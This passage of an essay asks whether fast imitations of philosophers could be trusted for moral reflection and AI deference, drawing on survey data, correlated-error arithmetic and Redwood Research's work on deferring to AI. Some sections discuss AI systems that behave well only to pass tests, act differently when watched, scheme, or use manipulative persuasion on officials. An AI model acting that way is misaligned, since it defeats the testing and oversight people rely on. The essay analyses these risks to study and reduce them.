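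The order of the trolley cases mattered too. Across all participants, 24% gave switching and pushing the same moral rating if they read the switch case first, and 45% did so if they read it second. Philosophers were no less affected than other academics. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated their two cases the same was 26% when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second, although some of them read a version in which the man fell through a trapdoor rather than being pushed. The shift was larger than among the other philosophers, but the difference could have been due to chance.

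Nothing the researchers tried reduced the effects. Participants in the reflection group spent about twice as long on the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds on the first one, but order affected them just as much. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem, or among those who claimed expertise on it. But the effect of order on principles did not reappear. This time 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after reading the switch case first, and 62% after reading it second.

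The effect of wording might not be a mistake. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600. It would then be reasonable to prefer the certain option under the first wording and the gamble under the other. But this reading should have had the same effect on the next question participants saw, and their answers to that question moved closer to an even split.

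A minute and a half is also very little time to reflect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their results surprising, and would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem, to be swayed by the order of the cases, but they had found no level of expertise at which the effect shrank. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the findings about order.

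Philosophers seem to be good at other kinds of reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers outperformed other people on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers at evaluating arguments. Byrd's review, *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy*, reports that reflective reasoning is associated with better judgements in various fields, though its role in philosophy may depend on factors that researchers have not yet identified. More time might therefore help Ruth find an invalid step in an argument, but do little to correct her judgement about a case if that judgement depends on how she first heard the case.

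A perfect copy of Ruth would be just as sensitive to order and wording as she is. In a tree of copies, the copy that asks a question also chooses its wording, and might ask either how many duplicates would lose their vote or how many would keep it. But operators can reset a copy and show it the same cases in the opposite order, which no experimenter can do with a person. If the copy's verdict changes, they know not to rely on it, although they still have to find out which verdict is better.

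### A divided profession that changes slowly

Philosophers disagree widely, so anyone who copies one of them is also choosing a set of answers. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey received responses from 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those invited. When asked whether someone would survive a teletransporter that rebuilds their body from new matter, 35% accepted or leaned toward survival and 40% toward death. They split 31% to 39% on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice. Fewer than half the respondents supported any one theory of personal identity, so if one of the listed theories is correct, most respondents did not accept it.

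The organisers had asked 30 of the same questions in 2009. Among people who answered both times, most views gained or lost less than two percentage points relative to their rivals. The largest shift was 5.9 points toward not flipping the switch in the trolley problem. The organisers thought the results fitted the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. But these are net figures, so they would not show two people swapping positions.

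Some of the change in the profession came from new people. Departments moved toward the view that some knowledge does not depend on experience, while the individuals who answered both surveys moved slightly the other way. The organisers attributed much of this difference to younger philosophers who hadn't taken the earlier survey. A population of copies with no new members would lose this source of change. It might make up for some of the loss by thinking for longer. A copy that runs a hundred times faster than a human can do 1,100 years of thinking in the eleven years between surveys, but nobody knows whether that much extra time would greatly change the views of people who barely change them in a decade.

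### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand judges

Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Voting therefore improves on individual judgment only when the voters are more often right than wrong, and it makes a wrong answer more likely when they are more often wrong.

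Copies of one philosopher don't make independent errors. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ, the average of n copies' judgements is only as reliable as the average from this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Number of copies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

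If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies give about as much information as two independent judges, and so do a million. Nobody has measured the correlation for copies of a philosopher, but it could well be higher than 0.5, because the copies start with the same memories and habits of thought.

Voting among copies can fail to correct a weakness they share. Suppose Ruth understands 60% of the questions in her field well, and each copy of her gets those right 88% of the time. She has a blind spot about the other 40%, and each copy gets those right only 18% of the time. Overall, a single copy is right 60% of the time, and the correlation between copies is about 0.5. A vote among 101 copies gets nearly all of the well-understood questions right and nearly all of the others wrong, so it is also right about 60% of the time, no more often than a single copy.

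The amount of disagreement would hardly help the operators find the blind spot. On the questions Ruth understands well, about 12% of copies disagree with the majority and are wrong. On the others, about 18% disagree and are right. An operator who saw 85 copies on one side and 16 on the other could not easily tell which kind of question it was.

Copies are still useful for finding counterexamples, but they will tend to look in the places where Ruth would look.

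### People in unfamiliar conditions

Better imitation would not address Dai's worry that people themselves may be unreliable. Machine-learning systems cope badly with distributional shift and fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make them go wrong. Dai expects human values to have similar weaknesses. People may behave sensibly only within a small range of situations, with no clear boundary, and badly almost everywhere outside it. Even well-meaning AI systems could take people outside that range by giving them power faster than they can develop morally. In looking for what people like best, such systems might in effect search for adversarial examples, including philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

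In Dai's example, a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient, and the player has to decide whether to shut it down. The answer might depend on whether the player saves the game first, or whether identical creatures are living in another copy. Refusing to shut anything down isn't safe either, because the game might be using resources that could do more good elsewhere.

One participant in the discussion trusted instinct more than reflection. If a grand theory implies that killing a class of people will bring about a golden age, people are right to reject it on instinct. Dai replied that instincts come from a narrow range of experience and can't be trusted far outside it, but later suggested that people should use instinct and reasoning to check each other. Both can fail at once, as when people reason their way to what they already want. Another researcher pointed out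 that human reasoning has worked well in conditions very different from those in which people evolved, whereas AI systems can fail on examples very close to their training data. This is a good reply for engineering, where people can see whether a bridge stands. It's harder to tell how well people have done on new moral questions, since only other people can judge the answers.

A fast copy of Ruth would be in unfamiliar conditions from the start. Her colleagues might all share her memories, and she might spend centuries reading arguments that other copies had selected because they seemed convincing. A perfect copy would respond as Ruth would, which might be badly. Dai has suggested giving emulated people a safe and familiar virtual environment with other people for company. This would help with loneliness and manipulation, but the questions they worked on would still be unfamiliar.

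Dai also worries that philosophical progress could come to follow the predictions of AI models of people. In a discussion with Christiano about AI assistants that protect their users from manipulation, Dai imagined an assistant that models what each of its user's acquaintances would naturally say and treats anything surprising as a sign that someone has manipulated the speaker. If Dai had a real change of mind that the model hadn't predicted, Dai's own assistant might warn that Christiano's assistant would treat mentioning it as a sign of manipulation. Ideas would spread only if the models predicted them, and people might no longer trust one another enough to improve the models together.

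Christiano replied that the assistants he had in mind would look at how a message was likely to affect its reader, without trying to judge whether someone had manipulated its sender. He thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. Dai asked how an assistant could tell a misleading philosophical argument from a good one if nobody knows which kinds of philosophical reasoning are reliable.

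An imitation of Ruth could cause the same problem without anyone using it as a filter. Suppose people have consulted it for years, and then Ruth, now seventy, announces that she no longer believes in one person, one vote. The imitation still does, so readers might decide that Ruth has become confused or that someone has influenced her. But even a perfect imitation could disagree with her, because it hasn't had the experiences that changed her mind. If readers dismissed her new view, they would be ignoring the kind of correction that comes from living with a view.

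### Years of reflection without interruption

Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, describes an almost ideal place to work out one's values, such as a comfortable house on a lake with unlimited time, an AI adviser, and copies of the thinker's brain for experiments. Even there, loneliness and boredom from years alone might distort the thinker's conclusions. Companions would help, but the thinker might adopt their values out of affection or try to impress them.

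Much of what usually keeps people's values practical would also be missing. Human discussion is partly a competition for status and resources. Without that competition, people might think more carefully, or they might adopt extreme values that they could never live by. The outside world would be paused, so no one would need help urgently, and someone who would otherwise have devoted their life to ending poverty might treat ethics more like a personal creative project. The strangeness of the situation could also cause a breakdown, or lead the thinker to settle on a set of values just to be finished.

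A perfect imitation would have the same problems as the person it copies. An imitation that never got bored might be easier to work with, but it would be less like Ruth. Nobody could say how a Ruth without boredom should have changed her mind.

The order in which people meet ideas matters here too. Gloor suggests using copies of a person to find out what they would value if they had read Derek Parfit after a certain blog instead of before it. If the copies confidently reached very different values, Gloor would conclude that the person's values are under-defined, meaning that there is no uniquely correct account of them for more reflection to reveal. Gloor therefore thinks people may reasonably settle some moral convictions before they start reflecting. Designing the perfect period of reflection also takes judgement, and people may have more reliable intuitions about familiar moral questions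 than about experiments on copies of themselves.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) already tried to avoid the effects of isolation. It proposed that an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky did not want the AI to predict what each person would decide alone in a padded cell, because people normally develop by interacting with one another, and some of those interactions make them kinder. Under the proposal, if the predictions diverged too much, the AI should leave the decision open instead of guessing.

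### When all the judgements fit together

Ruth's copy might eventually stop changing its mind because its principles and judgements all fit together. Knight's encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the pursuit of this state as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Ideally, the thinker would consider every plausible principle and all the arguments for and against it. No human can do that, but fast copies could come much closer, which is an advantage of the proposal.

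But an argument makes a difference only if it changes what the thinker judges to be right. Knight points out that someone can be well informed, calm and impartial and still be confident in a gross moral mistake. Some philosophers would exclude starting judgements that contradict one another or rest on factual errors, and others would exclude any that lack justification. Defenders of the method mostly reject such rules because they think the process itself should determine which judgements are justified. They can also say that the method allows radical changes of mind, even something like a religious conversion, but it doesn't guarantee them. A scholar who defended the divine right of kings could reach an equilibrium in which his views about God, kings and subjects all supported one another, and a faster AI copy of him would reach the same equilibrium sooner.

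Stephen Butterfill's lecture slides, *reflective equilibrium*, present a dilemma about where the process should start. If Ruth begins with her immediate judgements about unfamiliar cases, such as an election with a million duplicates, she has no good reason to trust them. If she begins only with familiar cases, she has no good reason to think her conclusions will apply to unfamiliar ones. More thinking may not solve this. Living alongside digital people for a few decades might, because their elections would become familiar, but a fast copy would still have to wait for those decades to pass.

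Elijah Millgram, in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that reflective equilibrium works only for a narrow range of purposes, and concludes that nobody can count on the search for it to drive changes of theory throughout philosophy. If he is right, a copy given a thousand years to think might keep most of its theories because nothing forced it to reconsider them.

### Copying people who disagree

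Builders could restore criticism by copying many philosophers who disagree. Copies of twenty-five people whose errors had a correlation of 0.1 would be equivalent to about seven independent judges, while a thousand copies of Ruth with a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to two. The copied critics would also think as fast as the copies they criticised, so a dispute that took fifty years among living philosophers might take six months.

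This is the best reply to the problem of shared blind spots, but its value comes more from the objections people raise than from their votes. When most philosophers are wrong about a question, adding more voters would only make the wrong answer more certain to win. A philosopher with an unpopular view can still point out a flaw that the others would never have looked for. Builders would therefore need to preserve minority views and record the reasons for them along with the result of the vote.

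Disagreement might also fade. If 25 copies argue with one another for a thousand years, they will probably come to share assumptions, and their errors will become more correlated. Builders could keep several groups apart and compare their conclusions, but each group would then have fewer critics.

All the groups would share some errors. About 80% of the philosophers who completed the 2020 survey said they belonged to the analytic tradition, more than three-quarters were men, and more than half worked in the United States. A builder could recruit more widely, but would find it harder to avoid errors that all humans share. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, discusses the argument that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that undermines them. For example, people might favour their own relatives because doing so helped their ancestors' genes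 survive, whether or not it is morally right. Dale and Saad argue that many approaches to aligning AI have to deal with this problem. Copying everyone alive would not remove such a bias. But people did think of the argument, so they can still discover a bias that everyone shares.

### Keeping living philosophers involved

Living philosophers would give the copies access to new scientific results, new generations and experience of the world, but would also slow them down. If Ruth spent a week reviewing each month of a copy's work, the copy would do only about four years of thinking for each year of news and experience, instead of a hundred. In the earlier example, it would build about twenty years of work on a mistake before experience exposed it, instead of five hundred.

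However, the living philosophers would have to remain independent. If a thousand copies produced far more than anyone could read, people would depend on summaries, and the copies would decide what went into them. Philosophers' answers about the disease changed a lot when only the wording changed, so a summary could influence its readers without containing anything false. And if everyone learned philosophy from the same imitations, the next generation would start with the imitations' assumptions.

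Some philosophers could avoid this by working on a question for a year before reading what the copies had written about it. Universities could also protect courses and journals that did not use imitations. These precautions would cost little compared with running the copies, but they would work only if people took the independent philosophers seriously when they disagreed with an imitation that everyone trusted. Dai's worry about models and expectations is most relevant here.

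### Is slow correction good enough?

Defenders of imitation can accept nearly all of these criticisms and still argue that slow correction is better than none. An AI built to follow one moral theory might never abandon it, and an AI trained on human approval might keep producing whatever its graders liked. A copy of Ruth could at least come to see that she had been wrong. In the survey, 88% of the philosophers who responded thought their subject had made at least a little progress, though they are hardly neutral judges.

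This is a good argument for preferring imitations to an AI that can't correct itself, but a weaker one for preferring them to living philosophers, who already have every means of correction listed in the table. Imitations would speed up second thoughts and, if builders copied the right people, criticism. They would not slow down the other kinds of correction, but people would still have to wait for those before acting on the imitations' conclusions.

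A government with five hundred years of careful reasoning in favour of a policy might see no reason to wait another five, even though there had been only five years of experience that could have contradicted that reasoning. A later government might be able to repeal a voting rule for duplicates, but a mistake in the settlement of distant galaxies could be impossible to undo.

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI acting on predictions of what people would want should need much stronger agreement to do something than to refrain from it, especially if present-day people could not understand the reasons. The same rule would suit imitation philosophers. A few copies with a serious objection could delay an irreversible decision, and support from a thousand copies would not be enough to approve it. The rule would not help if the copies all had the same blind spot, because then none of them would object.

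## How could an imitation be tested before use?

Builders can compare an imitation of Ruth only with thinking that people have already done or can do while the builders wait. In 2019, a commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested learning as much as possible from such comparisons.

### Models that check one another

The commenter doubted that anyone could know they had solved metaphilosophy, or could specify a single process of reasoning that would surely reach the right answers if protected and left to run forever. The commenter thought HCH was a good candidate but might have bugs, and therefore proposed building better and better models of how people do philosophy, then comparing them with each other and with human reasoning held out from training. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, and also agreed with several groups of people reasoning in protected conditions,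 builders could start to trust them. The builders would then take only actions that most of the models rated as good.

Each model would only have to find the proposed answer acceptable and not disastrous, even if its own answer would be different. Models of Schwitzgebel and Bostrom might recommend different voting rules for duplicates, but both would presumably reject giving a million new duplicates a vote each just before an election. Suppose there are five models, each of which wrongly accepts 10% of disastrous proposals. A rule that requires four approvals would let through about one disastrous proposal in 2,200 if the models' errors are independent, but one in ten if they all make the same errors.

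Dai replied that builders could easily miss an error because they didn't know to test for it. The models might fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that nobody has thought of yet. For example, someone who wrote a test in 1950 could not have included the trolley problem, which dates from 1967, or Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A model could have matched the philosophers of 1950 on every question they knew and still handled both problems badly.

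Dai thought the proposal might turn out well but was much riskier than two alternatives. One was to understand philosophy at least as well as people now understand mathematics and science. The other was to put some of the best AI researchers and philosophers in a safe and productive environment, with good rules for interacting and no time pressure. The group could delegate to other reasoning processes whenever it chose. Dai had not worked out the details but did not expect them to be hugely difficult.

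Such a group could recognise new kinds of problems that a fixed set of test questions would not cover. But somebody would have to hold off every rival AI project while the group worked, perhaps for decades, and people are interested in fast imitations mainly because they doubt they will have that long. A smaller version of the group would still be useful, because even a year of its recorded work would give builders better material for comparison than published papers do.

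### Predicting changes of mind that have already happened

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She seems to learn something when she first sees red, so Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical, a view he later abandoned. A builder could train a model on Jackson's work up to 1990, let it continue thinking, and see whether it also abandoned that view, and for similar reasons.

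The model's training data must not mention Jackson's change of mind. Current language models were trained on text that does, so the builder would have to train a new one from scratch on older text. Greenblatt and Stastny recommend this kind of control in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 Redwood Research essay about letting AI systems take over important work. They also suggest testing AI on unpublished conceptual research. An imitation could similarly be tested on the philosopher's private notebooks and letters.

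Philosophers change their minds so rarely that a useless model can score well on overall accuracy. If Ruth changed three of her hundred positions in the years after the cut-off, a model that predicted no changes would be right 97% of the time. Builders should instead count how many of the three changes the model predicted, and how many it predicted that never happened. Three changes are too few to distinguish skill from luck, though. Testing imitations of fifty philosophers might provide 150 changes, but that would test the method in general, and the method could still have failed on Ruth.

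Some changes of mind also have causes outside the philosopher's own thinking. If a conversation at a conference changed Ruth's mind, no model could have predicted the change without knowing about the conversation. Builders could give the model the books she read, in the order she read them, and test only how it responds. They would still learn nothing about limits she has not reached, such as her tenth counterexample.

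### A month on the same problem

Ruth could also spend a month on a problem that is new to her while her imitation works on it separately. They would start with the same reading, and Ruth would not see the imitation's work until she had finished. At 30 times human speed, the imitation would need only a day, so builders could run it a hundred times and see how much its conclusions varied.

The builders need the repeated runs because Ruth might have reached a different conclusion that month. If 70 of the hundred runs favour a shared vote for duplicates and Ruth does too, the imitation may be good, but many poor imitations would also have passed. If none of the runs reaches her conclusion, something is probably wrong. Her notes would help the builders find the problem by letting them compare the arguments she considered and dropped with the imitation's.

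This test is slow. Even if the builders can agree on what counts as a failure and the imitation passes every month for a year, it might still fail on up to 22% of similar problems, at the usual 95% confidence level. To get that figure below 1%, Ruth would need 299 months without a failure, or about 25 years. Twenty-five philosophers, each with their own imitation, could do the same amount of testing in a year, but the result would again be an average failure rate for the method.

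A faster imitation doesn't help, because Ruth can't check its work any faster. Redwood Research notes that developers can run very long trials of fast AI systems. A system running at 50 times human speed could do several years' worth of human work in a trial a fifth as long as its intended job. But in subjects like philosophy, people may need many months or even years to check that much work.

Builders could try to extrapolate from shorter tasks. Redwood Research would like graphs of how well AI systems behave on long, hard-to-check tasks after training on shorter or easier ones, though it doesn't expect such clean measurements. For Ruth, builders could train one version on her answers to one-hour questions and test it on questions she had considered for a day. They could train another on the day-long questions and test it on week-long ones. If the imitation lost little accuracy each time,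 they would have some reason to trust it with month-long questions. But accuracy could fall slowly until the tenth counterexample and then collapse.

### Copies built in different ways

The builders could train one imitation of Ruth on her books and another on recordings of her thinking aloud. If the two disagree about what she would conclude, at least one is wrong about her, unless she could have reached either conclusion. The builders then know which question to ask her. Comparing the imitations takes none of her time until they disagree, and it is the only one of these tests that could cover a thousand years of thought.

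Their agreement is harder to interpret, because they may make the same mistakes. Suppose Ruth writes down her answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and keeps them secret, and two imitations each get 80 right. If their errors are independent, they agree on about 68 questions and are right on 94% of those. If they share 15 errors, they agree on 90 questions and are right on only 83% of those, hardly better than either imitation alone.

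Builders could measure this overlap on questions Ruth can answer today. But it might be larger on questions she has never faced, because both imitations might make the same guess where her record has no answer.

### Keeping the tests honest

A test becomes less informative when builders train the imitation on it, or even when they keep adjusting the imitation until it passes. Redwood Research suggests developing a system against one set of tests and checking it on another set as different as possible. It also discusses a test that is easy to run, in which another AI judges how closely an answer resembles a human's. This measure is flawed for an AI meant to find the best answer, which may differ from what people would guess, but it suits an imitation much better because resemblance is the goal. Style could still fool the AI judge, as it fooled people in the Dennett experiment.

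Redwood Research assumes that developers have separately ruled out AI systems that behave well only to get through testing. A system that learned from reward might have a reason to pretend to be like Ruth, but an accurate imitation of her would not. Redwood Research also warns that people could tamper with the training data, and that a system may simply behave differently when it's obvious that someone is testing it.

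### Reading what an imitation writes

People could also supervise the imitation while it works. At 30 times human speed, an imitation that runs day and night produces 720 hours of thought a day. Reading all of it at the speed of human thought would take 90 people working eight hours a day, or about 70,000 people if all 781 copies in the voting tree ran continuously. One reader could keep up with a single imitation that ran for 16 minutes a day.

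Reading an argument is usually faster than thinking of it. At ten times the pace, a reader would cover 11% of the day's work, but would be more likely to miss the step where a difficult argument fails. Reading a random sample works fairly well for finding recurring mistakes. If a bad definition appears in 50 of the 720 hours, someone who reads eight of the 720 hours at random has a 44% chance of seeing it. If the mistake appears in only one hour, the chance is about 1%, and the reader still has to recognise it.

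Much of the imitation's day may go into ideas that it later drops, so a reader would often do better to start from its conclusion and trace the steps that led there. The reader would then miss any good idea that the imitation dropped by mistake. Ruth could reduce this risk by asking for a list of dropped ideas and checking some herself.

### What can wait, and what can't

Carlsmith proposes leaving demanding philosophy until later. People would first build AI systems that don't go rogue and that can do useful work without closely resembling humans. He thinks this work includes experimental research on alignment and, more controversially, much conceptual research, such as making the case that a new kind of AI is safe to deploy. People could then use these systems to work out how to handle problems that require a closer resemblance, such as policy on space colonisation. The systems might help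 them train more human-like AI, develop brain emulation, or find better ways to use ordinary human judgement.

Imitation philosophers would mostly belong to the later stage under this plan, and the earlier AI systems could help build them. But those systems couldn't shorten the months that Ruth has to spend on test problems, so anyone who expects to want an imitation of her later should start recording her work now and keep some of the recordings out of all training data.

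Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation because it can't wait for the later stage. An imitation might help here quite early by judging what other AI systems say to people. Its task would be narrow, and builders could test it more quickly than an imitation that has to think for months.

For example, Ruth could read a conversation between an AI and a user and say whether the AI manipulated the user. The builders would then show her the AI's private reasoning and the other replies it had considered, and ask her again. They could train the imitation only on her first verdicts, give it the extra information, and see whether it predicts her second verdicts. At ten conversations a day, Ruth could judge 299 in 30 working days instead of 25 years. The test wouldn't cover the manipulation Carlsmith worries about most, which is so subtle that Ruth would miss it even with all the information.

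### Deferring to AI near the top of human ability

Redwood Research considers full deference, a larger handover in which AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, making strategic decisions and dealing with outside dangers such as rival AI projects. It would start with systems about as capable as the best human experts, because more capable ones would be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. Even these systems might run more than 30 times faster than people. They would accept correction and shutdown, and people would keep the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the rest of the universe.

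The first systems would only have to be good enough to make their successors more trustworthy, which would then do the same for theirs. Redwood Research calls this a "Basin of Good Deference" and is fairly confident that something like it exists, but is unsure how hard it is to reach. If the first systems are good, it guesses that they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. It still considers deferring in a rush hugely risky and would much rather have more time.

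Redwood Research's standard for the first systems is that the outcome should be about as acceptable as if a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers did the work, and it suggests picturing a diverse group of emulated human minds. Imitation is relevant because faithful imitations of such people would meet this standard almost by definition. But Redwood Research plans to meet it with more ordinary training methods, and expects plans that rely on actual emulated minds to be harder to carry out.

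It also names four people who disagree strongly about AI risk, including Rohin Shah and Nate Soares, and says it would be enough for the systems' judgement to be as good as any of theirs. A worse choice among them might make the work five times slower. This flexibility is encouraging for safety research, where experiments can settle many disagreements, but much less so for questions of value, where the choice of whom to imitate may determine the answer.

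People might find it hard to keep questions of value for themselves. *Types of Handoff to AIs* compares the situation to a child king who trusts a grand vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. People who knew the long-run options only from an AI's summaries would be in much the same position as the king.

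Some questions of value will also come up too early to postpone. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI that lobbies a government to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. It has to decide how much persuasion it may use, perhaps while a rival AI it believes is hostile uses extreme persuasion on the same officials. It would then face Carlsmith's problem of manipulation with very little time to solve it.

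In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect, once these systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. This is more authority than Redwood Research would give AI. The values of a faithful imitation would change too, but builders could compare at least the early changes with those of the person it copies. Testers of a reflective AI that copies nobody would have no such comparison. They could check whether it was consistent and whether philosophers approved of its reasons, but not whether it had changed its mind when it should have.

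### Could imitations keep pace?

If developers can choose between an imitation and a more capable AI, the imitation has to be fast and capable enough to be worth using. Redwood Research doubts that extra speed matters much at first. People would need at least a few months to make it safe to defer to an AI, so it would hardly matter whether the AI then worked 20 or 500 times faster than they do.

How much speed matters depends on how much thinking the problem needs. Suppose people spend three months preparing. A problem that needs a year of thought would take 3.6 months in all at 20 times human speed, and just over three months at 500 times. A problem that needs fifty years of thought would take 33 months at 20 times human speed, and about four at 500 times. Philosophical problems may well be closer to the second kind, and a developer with a rival a year behind couldn't wait 33 months.

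Ability may be a bigger problem than speed. Wyeth expects imitation to need more computing power than its competitors, and Byrnes doubts that an imitation could learn as a person does. Bentham's Bulldog describes a future in which developers get competent philosophical decisions from better versions of broadly current AI models. These models would be wise and reflective, though they would not settle every philosophical question. If they arrived first, few developers would pay extra for an imitation of Ruth unless they specifically wanted to reach her conclusions.

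But an imitation would only have to keep pace with some of the work. Redwood Research allows for partial deference, in which AI systems take over some tasks while people keep doing others, and imitations could take the tasks that people are too slow for. Suppose 10,000 AI systems work at 50 times human speed, and one in every 10,000 hours of their work raises a question that needs an hour of philosophical thought. Those questions would require 50 hours of philosophy every hour. Two imitations running at 30 times human speed could handle that, while it would take 150 living philosophers working eight-hour shifts.

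The other AI systems would decide which questions to send and how to word them, so builders would have to test the imitation against those systems as well. Builders could reward an AI for persuading the imitation to accept something that Ruth has rejected, then show Ruth the same arguments. If the arguments persuade the imitation but not Ruth, the imitation isn't faithful enough to supervise an AI that can search for such arguments. If they persuade Ruth too, the imitation has passed the test, though the arguments may still be bad.
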